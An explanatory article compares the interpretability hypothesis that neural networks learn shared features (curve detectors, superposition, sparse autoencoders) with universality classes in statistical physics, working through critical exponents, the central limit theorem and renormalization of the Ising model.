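# Universality of learned features in neural networks and universality classes in physics

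## The two claims and the terms they use

"Universality" refers to separate claims in interpretability and statistical physics. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Its universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In statistical physics, universality means that systems with quite different microscopic make-up follow the same power laws as they approach certain phase transitions.

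The usual example in neural networks is the curve detector, a unit in an image-recognition model that responds to a curved line in a particular orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, reported such units in every vision model they had explored in detail. The usual example in physics pairs a fluid with a magnet. The difference in density between a fluid's liquid and vapour shrinks to zero as the fluid warms towards its critical point, and so does a magnet's magnetization as the magnet warms towards its own critical temperature. Both quantities vanish in proportion to the remaining temperature difference raised to a power of about 0.32.

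### Features and circuits

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. A layer of n neurons therefore turns each input into n activations, which form a vector in n-dimensional space.

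A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. If **a** is the vector of activations and **d** is a vector of length one along that direction, the strength of the feature for a given input is the dot product **d** · **a**. In the simplest case the direction lies along one axis, so the feature is a single neuron. The best-known curve detectors are ten such neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in its own preferred orientation, and together they cover most orientations.

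Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying these ten neurons. For one neuron, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Images that activated the neuron strongly reliably showed a curve, and simple drawings of curves could raise its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Images that activated it weakly matched the label less consistently. When images were weighted by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Even this carefully studied feature therefore fits its label only to a degree, which makes it harder to decide whether a second network has the same feature.

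A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mainly from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights links each early detector to each later one. Where the two share an orientation, the grid has positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of tangent at every point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the later neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe setting all the weights by hand in this pattern and getting units that behaved much like the learned ones. This is good evidence that they had understood the circuit in InceptionV1, but it doesn't show whether another network builds its curve detectors in the same way.

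Two networks with the same design and training data can still end up with different weights. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing the seed changes the final weights. Some of the difference is trivial, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network computing the same function. A claim of universal features therefore cannot mean that the neuron with a given number does the same job in every network. Researchers have to search for its counterpart in each network, and the result depends partly on the rules they use for the search.

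### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and they traced one way they arise in this network. A middle layer contains a detector that responds only to cars, built from detectors for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

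They call this superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the first feature is present with strength 1 and the others are absent, the dot product of the layer's activations with each feature's direction is 1 for the first and −0.5 for the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so all three strengths are recovered exactly. If two features are present at once, each with strength 1, the dot product for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together,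 which is roughly true of cars and dogs.

Two networks might represent exactly the same features but distribute them across their neurons differently, so comparing the networks neuron by neuron would not reveal the match.

Researchers now mostly try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, separately trained network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. In one line:

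**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ, where **f** = ReLU(W**a** + **c**)

Here **d**₁ to **d**ₘ are the dictionary directions, with m usually much larger than the number of neurons, and f₁ to fₘ are their strengths for a given input. The matrix W and the offsets **b** and **c** are learned along with the directions. In its basic form, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero on any one input. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, where polysemantic neurons had obstructed the original circuit analysis.

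An SAE has its own random seed, and whoever trains it chooses the dictionary size and penalty weight. A list of SAE features therefore depends on two training runs, the network's and the SAE's, so a difference between two lists may come from the networks or from the SAEs.

### Phase transitions and critical exponents

When water boils in an open pan, its density drops abruptly. At higher pressure, it boils at a higher temperature, and the liquid and vapour differ less in density. At a certain pressure and temperature, called the critical point, this difference disappears and the two become indistinguishable. A transition in which the difference between the phases goes smoothly to zero is called a continuous phase transition. In *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, Pelissetto and Vicari (2002) trace the subject to Thomas Andrews, who found a critical point in carbon dioxide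 in the nineteenth century, and to Pierre Curie, who studied the loss of magnetism in iron thirty years later and noticed the resemblance.

The order parameter is the quantity that vanishes at the transition. For a magnet it is the magnetization M, and for a fluid it is the difference between the density and its critical value. In the simplest models, the magnet and the fluid correspond exactly. The Ising model, the standard idealisation of a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, puts a spin s of +1 or −1 on each site of a lattice and gives neighbouring spins a lower energy when they match. A lattice gas has an occupation ρ of 1 or 0 at each site, for one particle or none. Substituting s = 2ρ − 1 turns the first model into the second. The physically interesting claim is that real fluids, which are not confined to a lattice, have the same exponents close to the critical point.

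The correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated, gives a hint of the reason. Far from the transition, it spans a few atoms or molecules. At a continuous transition, it grows without limit, which suggests that details on the scale of single atoms become unimportant. Physicists derive this result with the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly averaging out fine detail and rescaling.

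A critical exponent is the power that governs how a quantity grows or vanishes near the transition. For the order parameter, just below the critical temperature Tc,

M ∝ (Tc − T)^β

The best theoretical value of β for this class of systems in three dimensions is close to 0.326. When a magnet is warmed to ten times closer to Tc, say from 1% below it to 0.1% below, its magnetization falls to 10^(−0.326), or 47%, of what it was. Another tenfold step leaves 22% of the original. The correlation length has a different exponent, ν, of about 0.63, and grows by a factor of 4.3 at each step. An older theory by Lev Landau, which averages over fluctuations, gives β = 1/2, so the first step would leave only 32% of the magnetization, a difference from 47% that an experiment can easily detect.

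The measurements support this, with some scatter. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists β = 0.315 ± 0.015 for the magnetic uranium compound U₃P₄. For the transition between liquid and vapour, *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* gives two results, 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002. These two differ by much more than their stated errors, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single experiment, but all three values are well below 1/2. Theory gives a more precise value. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) calculated ν and a further exponent, η, for the three-dimensional Ising model. The relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β = 0.32642.

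The fluid and the magnet still differ in most other properties, including their critical temperatures and the constant in front of the power law. Pelissetto and Vicari note that this constant depends on the system's microscopic parameters. Members of a class share the exponents, some ratios of these constants and the shape of certain curves.

### The universality claim of 2020

The best-known form of the network claim is the last of three that Olah and colleagues put forward in March 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The first two were that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The researchers knew that the third claim was not new. Earlier work, some of it under the name "convergent learning", had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, and it was already common knowledge that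 the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a given angle.

They offered two examples, the curve detector and the high-low frequency detector. A high-low frequency detector is a unit that responds to fine-grained texture on one side of its field of view and smooth texture on the other, apparently as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. They showed both detectors in the image networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported seeing a couple of such low-level features in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

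"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called all three of its claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It described its evidence for universality as "anecdotal". Chris Olah and his colleagues suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but they did not know whether the few low-level visual features that seemed universal were typical or exceptional.

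The essay also described what better evidence would look like. Correlation between neurons is too weak, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures despite being importantly different features. Stronger evidence would require characterising several features properly, showing that those same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. The essay did none of this. It predates the use of SAEs on language models and is better cited for the hypothesis than as proof of it.

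Spending months on ten neurons in InceptionV1 is reasonable if the findings also apply to other vision models, but otherwise researchers have to repeat the work for every new network. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if the hypothesis were true in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others do not, and they did not think that a negative answer would end the study of circuits.

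### Judging a claim of universal features

To judge such a claim, a reader first needs to know whether "universality" means the physicists' concept, the interpretability hypothesis or something looser. The reader then needs to know how a universality class arises in physics, what its members must have in common, and how well experiments confirm it. With the physics as a standard, one can restate the feature claim precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false. This includes deciding whether the claim is that every network learns the same specific features or only that their solutions belong to a common family.

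The next step is to measure how similar the networks are. Any two sets of activations will show some similarity, so a score means little until it is compared with what unrelated networks would get by chance. A high score for whole layers also does not guarantee that the individual features match. If a similarity survives these checks, it needs an explanation. Shared training data might be enough, or something in training might resemble the process by which physical systems lose their microscopic differences. That explanation should come before the question of which plans for inspecting or auditing networks can rely on shared features.

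## Which meaning of "universality" a claim uses

At least seven technical ideas are called "universality" or "universal", and most of them appear in papers about neural networks. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what may vary, what stays the same, and whether the claim rests on a mathematical proof, an approximate derivation, or observation.

| Sense | What may vary | What stays the same | Basis |
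|---|---|---|---|
| Universality classes in statistical physics | The material and its microscopic forces, within limits | Critical exponents and some ratios of constants | Observation and derivation, with proofs for a few models |
| Limit laws in probability and random matrix theory | The distribution of the individual random numbers | The distribution of their sum, or of a matrix's eigenvalues | Proof |
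| Feigenbaum's constants in dynamical systems | The formula of a map with one smooth, quadratic peak | The ratio δ = 4.669… between successive period doublings | Numerical observation, then derivation, then proof |
| Universal Turing machine | The computation | The machine that carries it out | Proof |
| Universal approximation theorems | The continuous function to approximate | The type of network that approximates it | Proof |
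| Gaussian universality in learning theory | The distribution of the data, for a given mean and covariance | The model's training and test error | Proof for some models, simulation for others |
| Universality hypothesis in interpretability | The seed and architecture, sometimes the data or task | Features and circuits | Observation |

### Many systems with the same result

The central limit theorem is the most familiar limit law. It applies to the sum of n independent random numbers from the same distribution, minus the expected total and divided by √n. As n grows, the distribution of this quantity approaches a bell curve. Coin flips and dice give the same curve, apart from its width. The error is also bounded. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the probability that the total lies below any chosen value differs from the bell curve's prediction by less than 0.005. The theorem requires the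 numbers to have a finite variance, and sums drawn from some distributions with very heavy tails never approach the bell curve.

Random matrix theory has similar results. If the entries of a large symmetric matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, its eigenvalues, once divided by the square root of the matrix's size, have a histogram close to a semicircle between −2 and 2. This holds whether the entries are coin flips or draws from a bell curve. Mathematicians have proved that the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues also follow a common law for broad classes of random matrices. Physicists have observed similar spacings between the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, but nobody has derived them from the forces inside the nucleus.

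Feigenbaum's constants come from repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). When r is slightly below 3, x settles on one value. Above 3 it alternates between two values, above about 3.4495 it cycles through four, above 3.5441 through eight and above 3.5644 through sixteen. The gaps between these thresholds shrink by a factor of 4.75, then 4.66, and in the limit by δ = 4.669… at each doubling. A second constant, about 2.503, describes how the pattern of x values shrinks. Replacing the parabola rx(1 − x) with a sine curve moves the thresholds but doesn't change either constant, because both curves are quadratic near their peaks. A flatter peak that follows a fourth power gives a different δ, about 7.28.

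Mitchell Feigenbaum made the discovery in August 1975, according to *A very brief history of universality in period doubling*. Two journals rejected his papers before the *Journal of Statistical Physics* published them in 1978 and 1979. He argued for the constants using the renormalization group, and Oscar Lanford completed a computer-assisted proof in 1982.

Gaussian universality is the sense most easily confused with the interpretability hypothesis, because it concerns machine learning and uses the word "features". It applies to a range of models whose output depends on a weighted sum of many features of the input and that are trained on a similarly large number of examples. Replacing the real features with Gaussian random numbers of the same mean and covariance leaves these models' training and test errors almost unchanged. This happens because, much as in the central limit theorem, a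 sum of many small contributions is roughly Gaussian even when the contributions are not. The result can fail if the model puts most of its weight on a few features. Where it holds, models with quite different features can have the same error, so it gives no reason to expect the features to match.

### One device for every task

In computation, "universal" has nearly the opposite meaning. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that is universal because it can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. Two universal machines may have completely different internal designs.

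Universal approximation theorems are about capacity in the same way. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, there is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units that stays within the tolerance everywhere in the region. It may need a great many units, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Nor does it imply that two networks computing the same function share any features. Between −1 and 1, these two formulas both give the absolute value of x exactly:

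|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

|x| = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

Each formula is a network with two hidden units. The first has one unit for how far x lies above zero and another for how far it lies below. The second replaces the below-zero unit with one for the distance from −1.

Machine learning researchers still use the capacity sense. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that the success of general-purpose AI is best understood through Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible computer programs. They also use the term "universal hypothesis class" for a set of candidate functions rich enough to fit any target. One of their examples shows why this richness does not lead to agreement. Suppose a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range,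 and a learner has seen three of its values. 19¹⁶ functions still fit, and they disagree about every remaining value. Which one the learner picks depends on its built-in preferences, so two learners with unlimited capacity would converge only if they also shared enough of those preferences.

In physics and interpretability, universality means that many different systems behave the same way in some respect. A paper showing that a type of network can compute anything uses the word in a different sense, so it is not evidence for universal features.

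### Where the word came from

In physics, the idea of universality is older than the word. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation for fluids with two constants that vary from fluid to fluid, one for the attraction between molecules and one for the space they take up. If one measures pressure, volume and temperature as multiples of their values at the critical point, both constants cancel, and every fluid that obeys the equation follows the same curves. Physicists called this the law of corresponding states.

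These curves give β = 1/2, the same wrong value as Landau's later theory. Leo Kadanoff notes in his history of the subject, *Theories of Matter* (2010), that Andrews's measurements on carbon dioxide were already inconsistent with this value. Few scientists paid attention, since no theory predicted a different one.

Kadanoff is usually credited with introducing the word "universality" to the subject. In 1966 he proposed grouping neighbouring spins into blocks to explain the power laws near a critical point, and his argument also suggested why different lattices should share their exponents. According to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022), he and Robert Griffiths formulated the universality hypothesis explicitly, in parallel, in 1971. Physicists in Moscow had been considering similar ideas. In *Kenneth Wilson in Moscow*, Polyakov (2015) recalls that one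 assumption in the theory of the time led at once to "universality", because small changes to a system's energy function would not affect its critical behaviour. He wrote this about half a century later, so the memoir is better evidence that physicists there had the idea than that they used the word.

Kadanoff (2014), in *Innovations in Statistical Physics*, describes how the work on scaling, universality and renormalization moved from critical phenomena into particle physics and relativity, and later into economics and biology. The founding papers of interpretability contain no sign that its researchers took the word "universality" from physics.

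The earlier of the two main papers, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), doesn't mention universality. It investigates whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features, and coins the term "convergent learning" for when they do. It cites no work on critical phenomena. Its closest citation is to an optimisation paper by Yann Dauphin and colleagues that draws on statistical physics, but it cites that paper for the observation that networks trained from different starting points often perform about equally well.

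Olah and colleagues used "universality" as the heading of their third claim in 2020, gave "convergent learning" as another name for it and cited the 2015 paper. None of their 44 references comes from statistical physics. They draw their comparisons from biology, asking whether it would make sense to study cells in general if every species had completely different organelles and proteins. They thank Brice Ménard, an astrophysicist, for comments on the essay, so they could have picked up the physicists' usage in conversation. Later work traces the hypothesis to the same two papers, for example in the opening paragraph of *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). No borrowing from physics is documented, so calling the word "borrowed" describes how readers hear it.

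### Rewriting the claim

A reader can find out what a sentence claims by replacing "universal" with "for all X in this range, Y agrees to within Z". X stands for the systems, Y for the quantity or structure they share, and Z for the largest difference that still counts as agreement. If the paper doesn't supply all three, the claim is too vague to test.

Kadanoff described universality loosely. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* quotes him as writing that a variety of systems can share "the very same qualitative features" and in some cases the same numbers. For the fluids and magnets of the previous section, though, physicists can specify X, Y and Z. X covers three-dimensional systems with short-range forces and a single-number order parameter, and Y is the exponent β. The three measured values in that section all lie within 0.015 of the theoretical 0.326,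 so Z is at most 0.015 for that small sample. A measurement of β = 0.40 in such a system, with a small and reliable error, would be a counterexample.

Ebtekar and colleagues write that "leading model classes are rapidly moving toward supporting general, even universal forms of computation". Here "universal" has the sense it has in Turing's universal machine, and a faithful paraphrase would be "for every computation X, some model in this class can carry it out". Out of context, the sentence might sound like a claim that AI models are becoming alike, but it can't be rewritten that way because it doesn't name anything on which different models agree.

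The third sentence is from Olah and colleagues' glossary, which defines a universal feature as "a feature which reliably forms across different models and tasks." The definition has the right form, but it does not specify which models and tasks it covers, how similar two features must be to count as the same one, or how often a feature must appear to form "reliably".

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how to fill in those blanks. They trained four networks with the same design, adapted from AlexNet, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random initial weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. For each unit in the first network, the researchers then found the unit in the same layer of the second network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. If a correlation above 0.5 counts as a match, the share of units with a match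 in the five convolutional layers, from first to last, was 83%, 63%, 37%, 8% and 25%. The rewritten claim would hold for most units only in the first two layers. The threshold is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.5 a linear prediction from one unit's activations explains only a quarter of the variance in the other's activations.

The answer also depends on Y. When Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted combination of units in the other network, they needed an average of only 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units in the two networks cover similar subspaces of activations, even where the individual units differ. The method worked poorly in the three later layers, for reasons they did not fully understand. They also compared the distributions of the units' average activations, which were almost identical in the two networks.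 A paper could call these networks universal based on the last comparison but not the first, so readers need to know which one it used.

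## How renormalization derives universality classes

Physicists use the renormalization group (RG) to calculate which systems share critical exponents. Each step averages over small groups of atoms or spins and rescales the result to match the form of the original description. Two systems belong to the same universality class if repeated steps take both descriptions to the same fixed point, a description that a further step leaves unchanged. Kenneth Wilson worked out the general theory in the early 1970s, building partly on Kadanoff's idea of grouping spins into blocks. The central limit theorem is an example of the same procedure outside physics.

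### The central limit theorem as a flow

The waiting time between clicks of a Geiger counter is random, and short waits are more common than long ones. Its distribution is exponential. Take two independent waiting times, add them and divide the total by √2:

X′ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2

Adding is the averaging step, since it replaces two numbers with one and discards their difference. Dividing by √2 is the rescaling step, which cancels the extra spread from adding. The next step combines two independent copies of X′ in the same way. After ten steps, the result is the sum of 1,024 waiting times divided by 32.

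A list of numbers called cumulants describes the distribution at each step. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with those of a bell curve. A bell curve has no cumulants beyond the second. When two independent variables are added, their cumulants add too, so each one doubles. Dividing a variable by √2 divides its n-th cumulant by 2^(n/2). One full step therefore gives

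κₙ′ = 2^(1 − n/2) κₙ

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | Relevant |
| Variance | 1 | Marginal |
| Third | 0.71 | Irrelevant |
| Fourth | 0.50 | Irrelevant |
| Fifth and higher | 0.35 or less | Irrelevant |

A parameter is called relevant if its deviation from the fixed point grows with each renormalization step, irrelevant if the deviation shrinks, and marginal if it does neither.

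The mean is relevant, so even a small mean eventually dominates everything else. To reach the fixed point, one has to make the mean exactly zero by subtracting the average waiting time at the start. If the average wait is one second, the shifted variable has variance 1, skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6. Because the variance is 1, the skewness and excess kurtosis equal the third and fourth cumulants. After ten steps the skewness has fallen to 2 × 2^(−5) = 0.0625 and the excess kurtosis to 6/1,024, or about 0.006.

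A coin flip that counts as +1 or −1 has the same mean and variance as the waiting time but a very different distribution. It takes only two values, and it has a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −2. After ten steps its excess kurtosis is about −0.002. Both variables approach the same bell curve, and the table gives the rate at which each difference between them disappears. The last noticeable difference is the skewness of the waiting times, which halves every two steps.

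The bell curve is the fixed point because adding two independent bell-curve variables gives another with twice the variance, and dividing by √2 restores the original variance. In *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, Jona-Lasinio derives the same factors as the cumulant rule, using a method that carries over to physics. He distorts the bell curve slightly, writes the distortion as a sum of standard shapes, and finds that each step multiplies the k-th shape by 2^(1 − k/2). This calculation is valid only for small distortions, whereas the cumulant rule is exact wherever the cumulants exist.

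Dividing by √2 does not work for heavy-tailed distributions whose sums never approach a bell curve. For example, the sum of two independent variables with the same Cauchy distribution must be divided by 2 to recover that distribution. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) obtained a family of such fixed points by changing the divisor, and studied which starting distributions each one attracts, in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*. Even sums of independent numbers therefore fall into several classes, depending on the tails of their distributions.

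### When the variables are correlated

Neighbouring spins in a magnet tend to align, so they are not independent. Jona-Lasinio describes a simplified model, originally due to Freeman Dyson, that adds this tendency to the calculation above. At the n-th step, after combining two blocks of spins into a variable x, one multiplies the probability of x by a constant times exp(g(c/2)ⁿx²). This makes large totals, and therefore aligned spins, more likely. The number g is larger at lower temperatures, and c, which lies between 1 and 2, controls how quickly the effect weakens as the blocks grow.

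If each spin starts with a bell-curve distribution of variance 1, the variance of a large block approaches 1/(1 − g/g꜀) when g is below the critical value g꜀ = 1/c − 1/2. This limit is 2 at half of g꜀ and 10 at 90% of g꜀. In both cases the block still follows a bell curve, as in the central limit theorem. At g꜀, the variance grows without limit. For c = 1.5 it grows by a factor of 4/3 at every step, and keeping it constant requires dividing by about 1.63 instead of 1.41.

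The limiting distribution can change too. For c above √2 it is still a bell curve, but below √2 the bell curve becomes unstable. Just below √2, the distribution converges instead to a new fixed point with an additional x⁴ term in its exponent, but only at the critical temperature. Jona-Lasinio concludes that deviations from the central limit theorem characterise a critical point.

### The two-dimensional Ising model

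The same steps give an estimate of the exponent ν for the two-dimensional Ising model. Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature, so K grows as the magnet cools. Each pair of neighbouring spins contributes a factor of e^K if they match and e^(−K) if they don't, and the probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to the product of these factors.

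It helps to begin with a single row of spins and remove every second one. Consider three neighbours in the row, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Removing the middle spin means adding up the weights for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. If s₁ and s₃ match, the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 2 cosh 2K. If they differ, the total is 2. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make matching more likely than differing by a factor of e^(2K′). The two descriptions agree if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which gives

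K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

The remaining spins are twice as far apart, and they form an Ising chain with coupling K′ when distance is measured in the new spacing. This step is exact. If K starts at 1, the next three values are 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. K shrinks from any finite starting value, so the chain looks hotter at larger scales and has no phase transition above absolute zero.

On a square lattice each spin has four neighbours, and removing it leaves the weight 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)). Reproducing this weight requires couplings across the diagonals and among all four spins, as well as between nearest neighbours, and the next step creates more. In *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013) call this a proliferation of couplings and explain that limiting it requires an approximation.

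Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff limited it by moving bonds. Suppose one wants to keep only every second row and every second column of the lattice. One slides the bonds of each unwanted row or column onto the neighbouring one that will stay, so that every bond there has strength 2K. The spins where two unwanted lines cross now have no bonds at all and drop out. The spins halfway between the corners that will stay now have only two neighbours, so the formula for the chain applies to them with 2K in place of K:

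K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

This time there is a value that reproduces itself, K* ≈ 0.305. Two starting values on either side of it show what happens nearby:

| Steps | Slightly too hot | Slightly too cold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.745 |

In the hotter magnet, K falls to 0, where the spins do not interact, while in the colder one K grows without limit and all the spins align. K* separates the two outcomes, so it is the critical point of the approximate model.

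The slope of the formula at K* gives the speed of the separation. The derivative of ½ ln cosh 4K is 2 tanh 4K, which equals about 1.68 at K*, so each step multiplies a small deviation from K* by 1.68. Each step also halves the correlation length, if one measures it in the current lattice spacing. Suppose a magnet starts at a small distance δ from K*, and its deviation takes n steps to reach some fixed size, say 0.1. Then δ × 1.68ⁿ = 0.1. At that point the correlation length is an unremarkable number of spacings, whatever δ was, so it must have started out 2ⁿ times longer. Eliminating n gives a correlation length proportional to δ^(−ν), with

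ν = ln 2 / ln 1.68 ≈ 1.34

The exact value is 1. Coming ten times closer to the critical temperature makes the correlation length ten times longer in the real model, but about 22 times longer in this approximation.

### Why the approximation misses

Moving a bond changes the model because the bond now couples a different pair of spins. The moved bonds are as strong as those left in place, so there is no reason to expect the error to be small. *The Merged Potts-Clock Model* (2023) points out that the recursion is exact for a different system, a hierarchical lattice built by repeatedly replacing each bond with a small network of bonds. The value 1.34 is therefore correct for that lattice. In three dimensions the recursion is even less accurate, giving ν as about 1.06 instead of 0.63.

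The order of the operations also affects the position of the fixed point. If one removes spins before moving bonds, it is at K = 0.609 instead of 0.305, while the exact critical value is 0.441. Meurice (2012), in *Accurate exponents from approximate tensor renormalizations*, notes that ν is the same in both cases. Both versions alternate the same two operations and differ only in where they begin, so this agreement is not independent support for ν = 1.34. The comparison shows, however, that the position of a fixed point can depend on how one sets up the calculation even when the exponent does not.

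Meurice also traced much of the error to using only one parameter. He described the interactions at each site with three numbers. In the ordinary Ising model, K determines all three, but one exact step of coarse-graining breaks the relationship between them. The Migdal-Kadanoff method effectively restores that relationship after every step. When Meurice let the three numbers vary separately, the critical K moved to 0.412 and ν to 0.987.

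Other methods that move interactions can come even closer, though not reliably. Efrati and colleagues list a square-lattice calculation that uses an adjustable parameter, chosen to minimise the error, and its results imply ν = 0.999. A similar calculation on a triangular lattice is far off, and they admit that they do not really know why the method fails there or why it does so well elsewhere. Allowing each spin three values instead of two did not improve it.

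More recent methods store the interactions in arrays of numbers called tensors and keep only the most important entries at each step. *Three-dimensional real space renormalization group with well-controlled approximations* (2024) explains that these methods have a built-in measure of the approximation error. Researchers can also keep more entries and check whether the answer improves. *Rotations, Negative Eigenvalues, and Newton Method in Tensor Network Renormalization Group* (Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov, 2024) uses such a method to locate the critical fixed point of the two-dimensional Ising model to about nine decimal places, for a fixed number of entries.

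A mathematical proof is harder. In 2025, the same three researchers proved that every tensor sufficiently close to the high-temperature fixed point flows into it. *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance* applies this result to the two-dimensional Ising model for K up to 0.12, well below the critical value of 0.441. They had yet to reach the goal of rigorously constructing the critical fixed point by this method. The exact solution of the two-dimensional model independently confirms its exponents, but the evidence for the flow that explains them comes from calculation and numerical work.

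### The general scheme

Most systems need more than one parameter, so let **K** be the list of all the couplings, including any that a step might create. One step of coarse-graining and rescaling turns **K** into a new list, **K**′ = R(**K**), and a fixed point is a list **K*** for which R(**K***) = **K***. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same two-part step for interpretability research, without claiming that neural networks are strictly renormalisable.

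Near the fixed point, the new deviations are approximately linear functions of the old ones. The coefficients form a matrix of derivatives, ∂K′ᵢ/∂Kⱼ, which replaces the slope in the one-parameter example. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of couplings that grows or shrinks without mixing with the others, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it changes in one step. If a step enlarges the lattice spacing by a factor b, each eigenvalue can be written as b^y. The combination is relevant if y is positive, irrelevant if y is negative and marginal if y is zero. The exponent y does not depend on b, because two steps with b = 2 must have the same effect as one with b = 4.

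An ordinary magnet has two relevant combinations. One corresponds to the temperature and the other to an external magnetic field. In d dimensions, their values of y determine the exponents:

ν = 1/y_T and β = (d − y_H)/y_T

For the two-dimensional Ising model, y_T = 1 and y_H = 15/8, so ν = 1 and β = 1/8. For the three-dimensional model, y_T is about 1.587 and y_H about 2.482, which gives ν = 0.630 and β = 0.326. The other standard exponents, such as those for the heat capacity and the response to a field, also follow from y_T and y_H. Physicists can therefore test the predicted relationships between exponents as well as the value of each one.

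The couplings at the fixed point are not universal, because they usually depend on how the blocks are formed. Jona-Lasinio explains that the exponents stay the same as long as a smooth change of variables turns one transformation into the other. Feigenbaum's constants fit the same scheme. The constant δ is the relevant eigenvalue of a transformation that composes a map with itself and rescales the result. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) treats Feigenbaum's constants and the central limit theorem as different fixed points within a common framework.

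### What fixes the class

For continuous transitions like those of fluids and magnets, three properties usually determine the class: the dimension of the system, the symmetry of its order parameter and the range of its forces. Averaging over blocks leaves all three unchanged. Blocks in a three-dimensional material still form a three-dimensional lattice. If flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, flipping every block does so too. Forces that reach only a few atoms produce couplings between blocks that also fade quickly with distance. The best theoretical values for systems with short-range forces show how much the first two properties matter:

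| Order parameter | Dimension | β | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number (Ising) | 2 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Single number (Ising) | 3 | 0.326 | 0.630 |
| Single number (Ising) | More than 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrow in a plane (XY) | 3 | 0.349 | 0.672 |
| Arrow in space (Heisenberg) | 3 | 0.369 | 0.711 |

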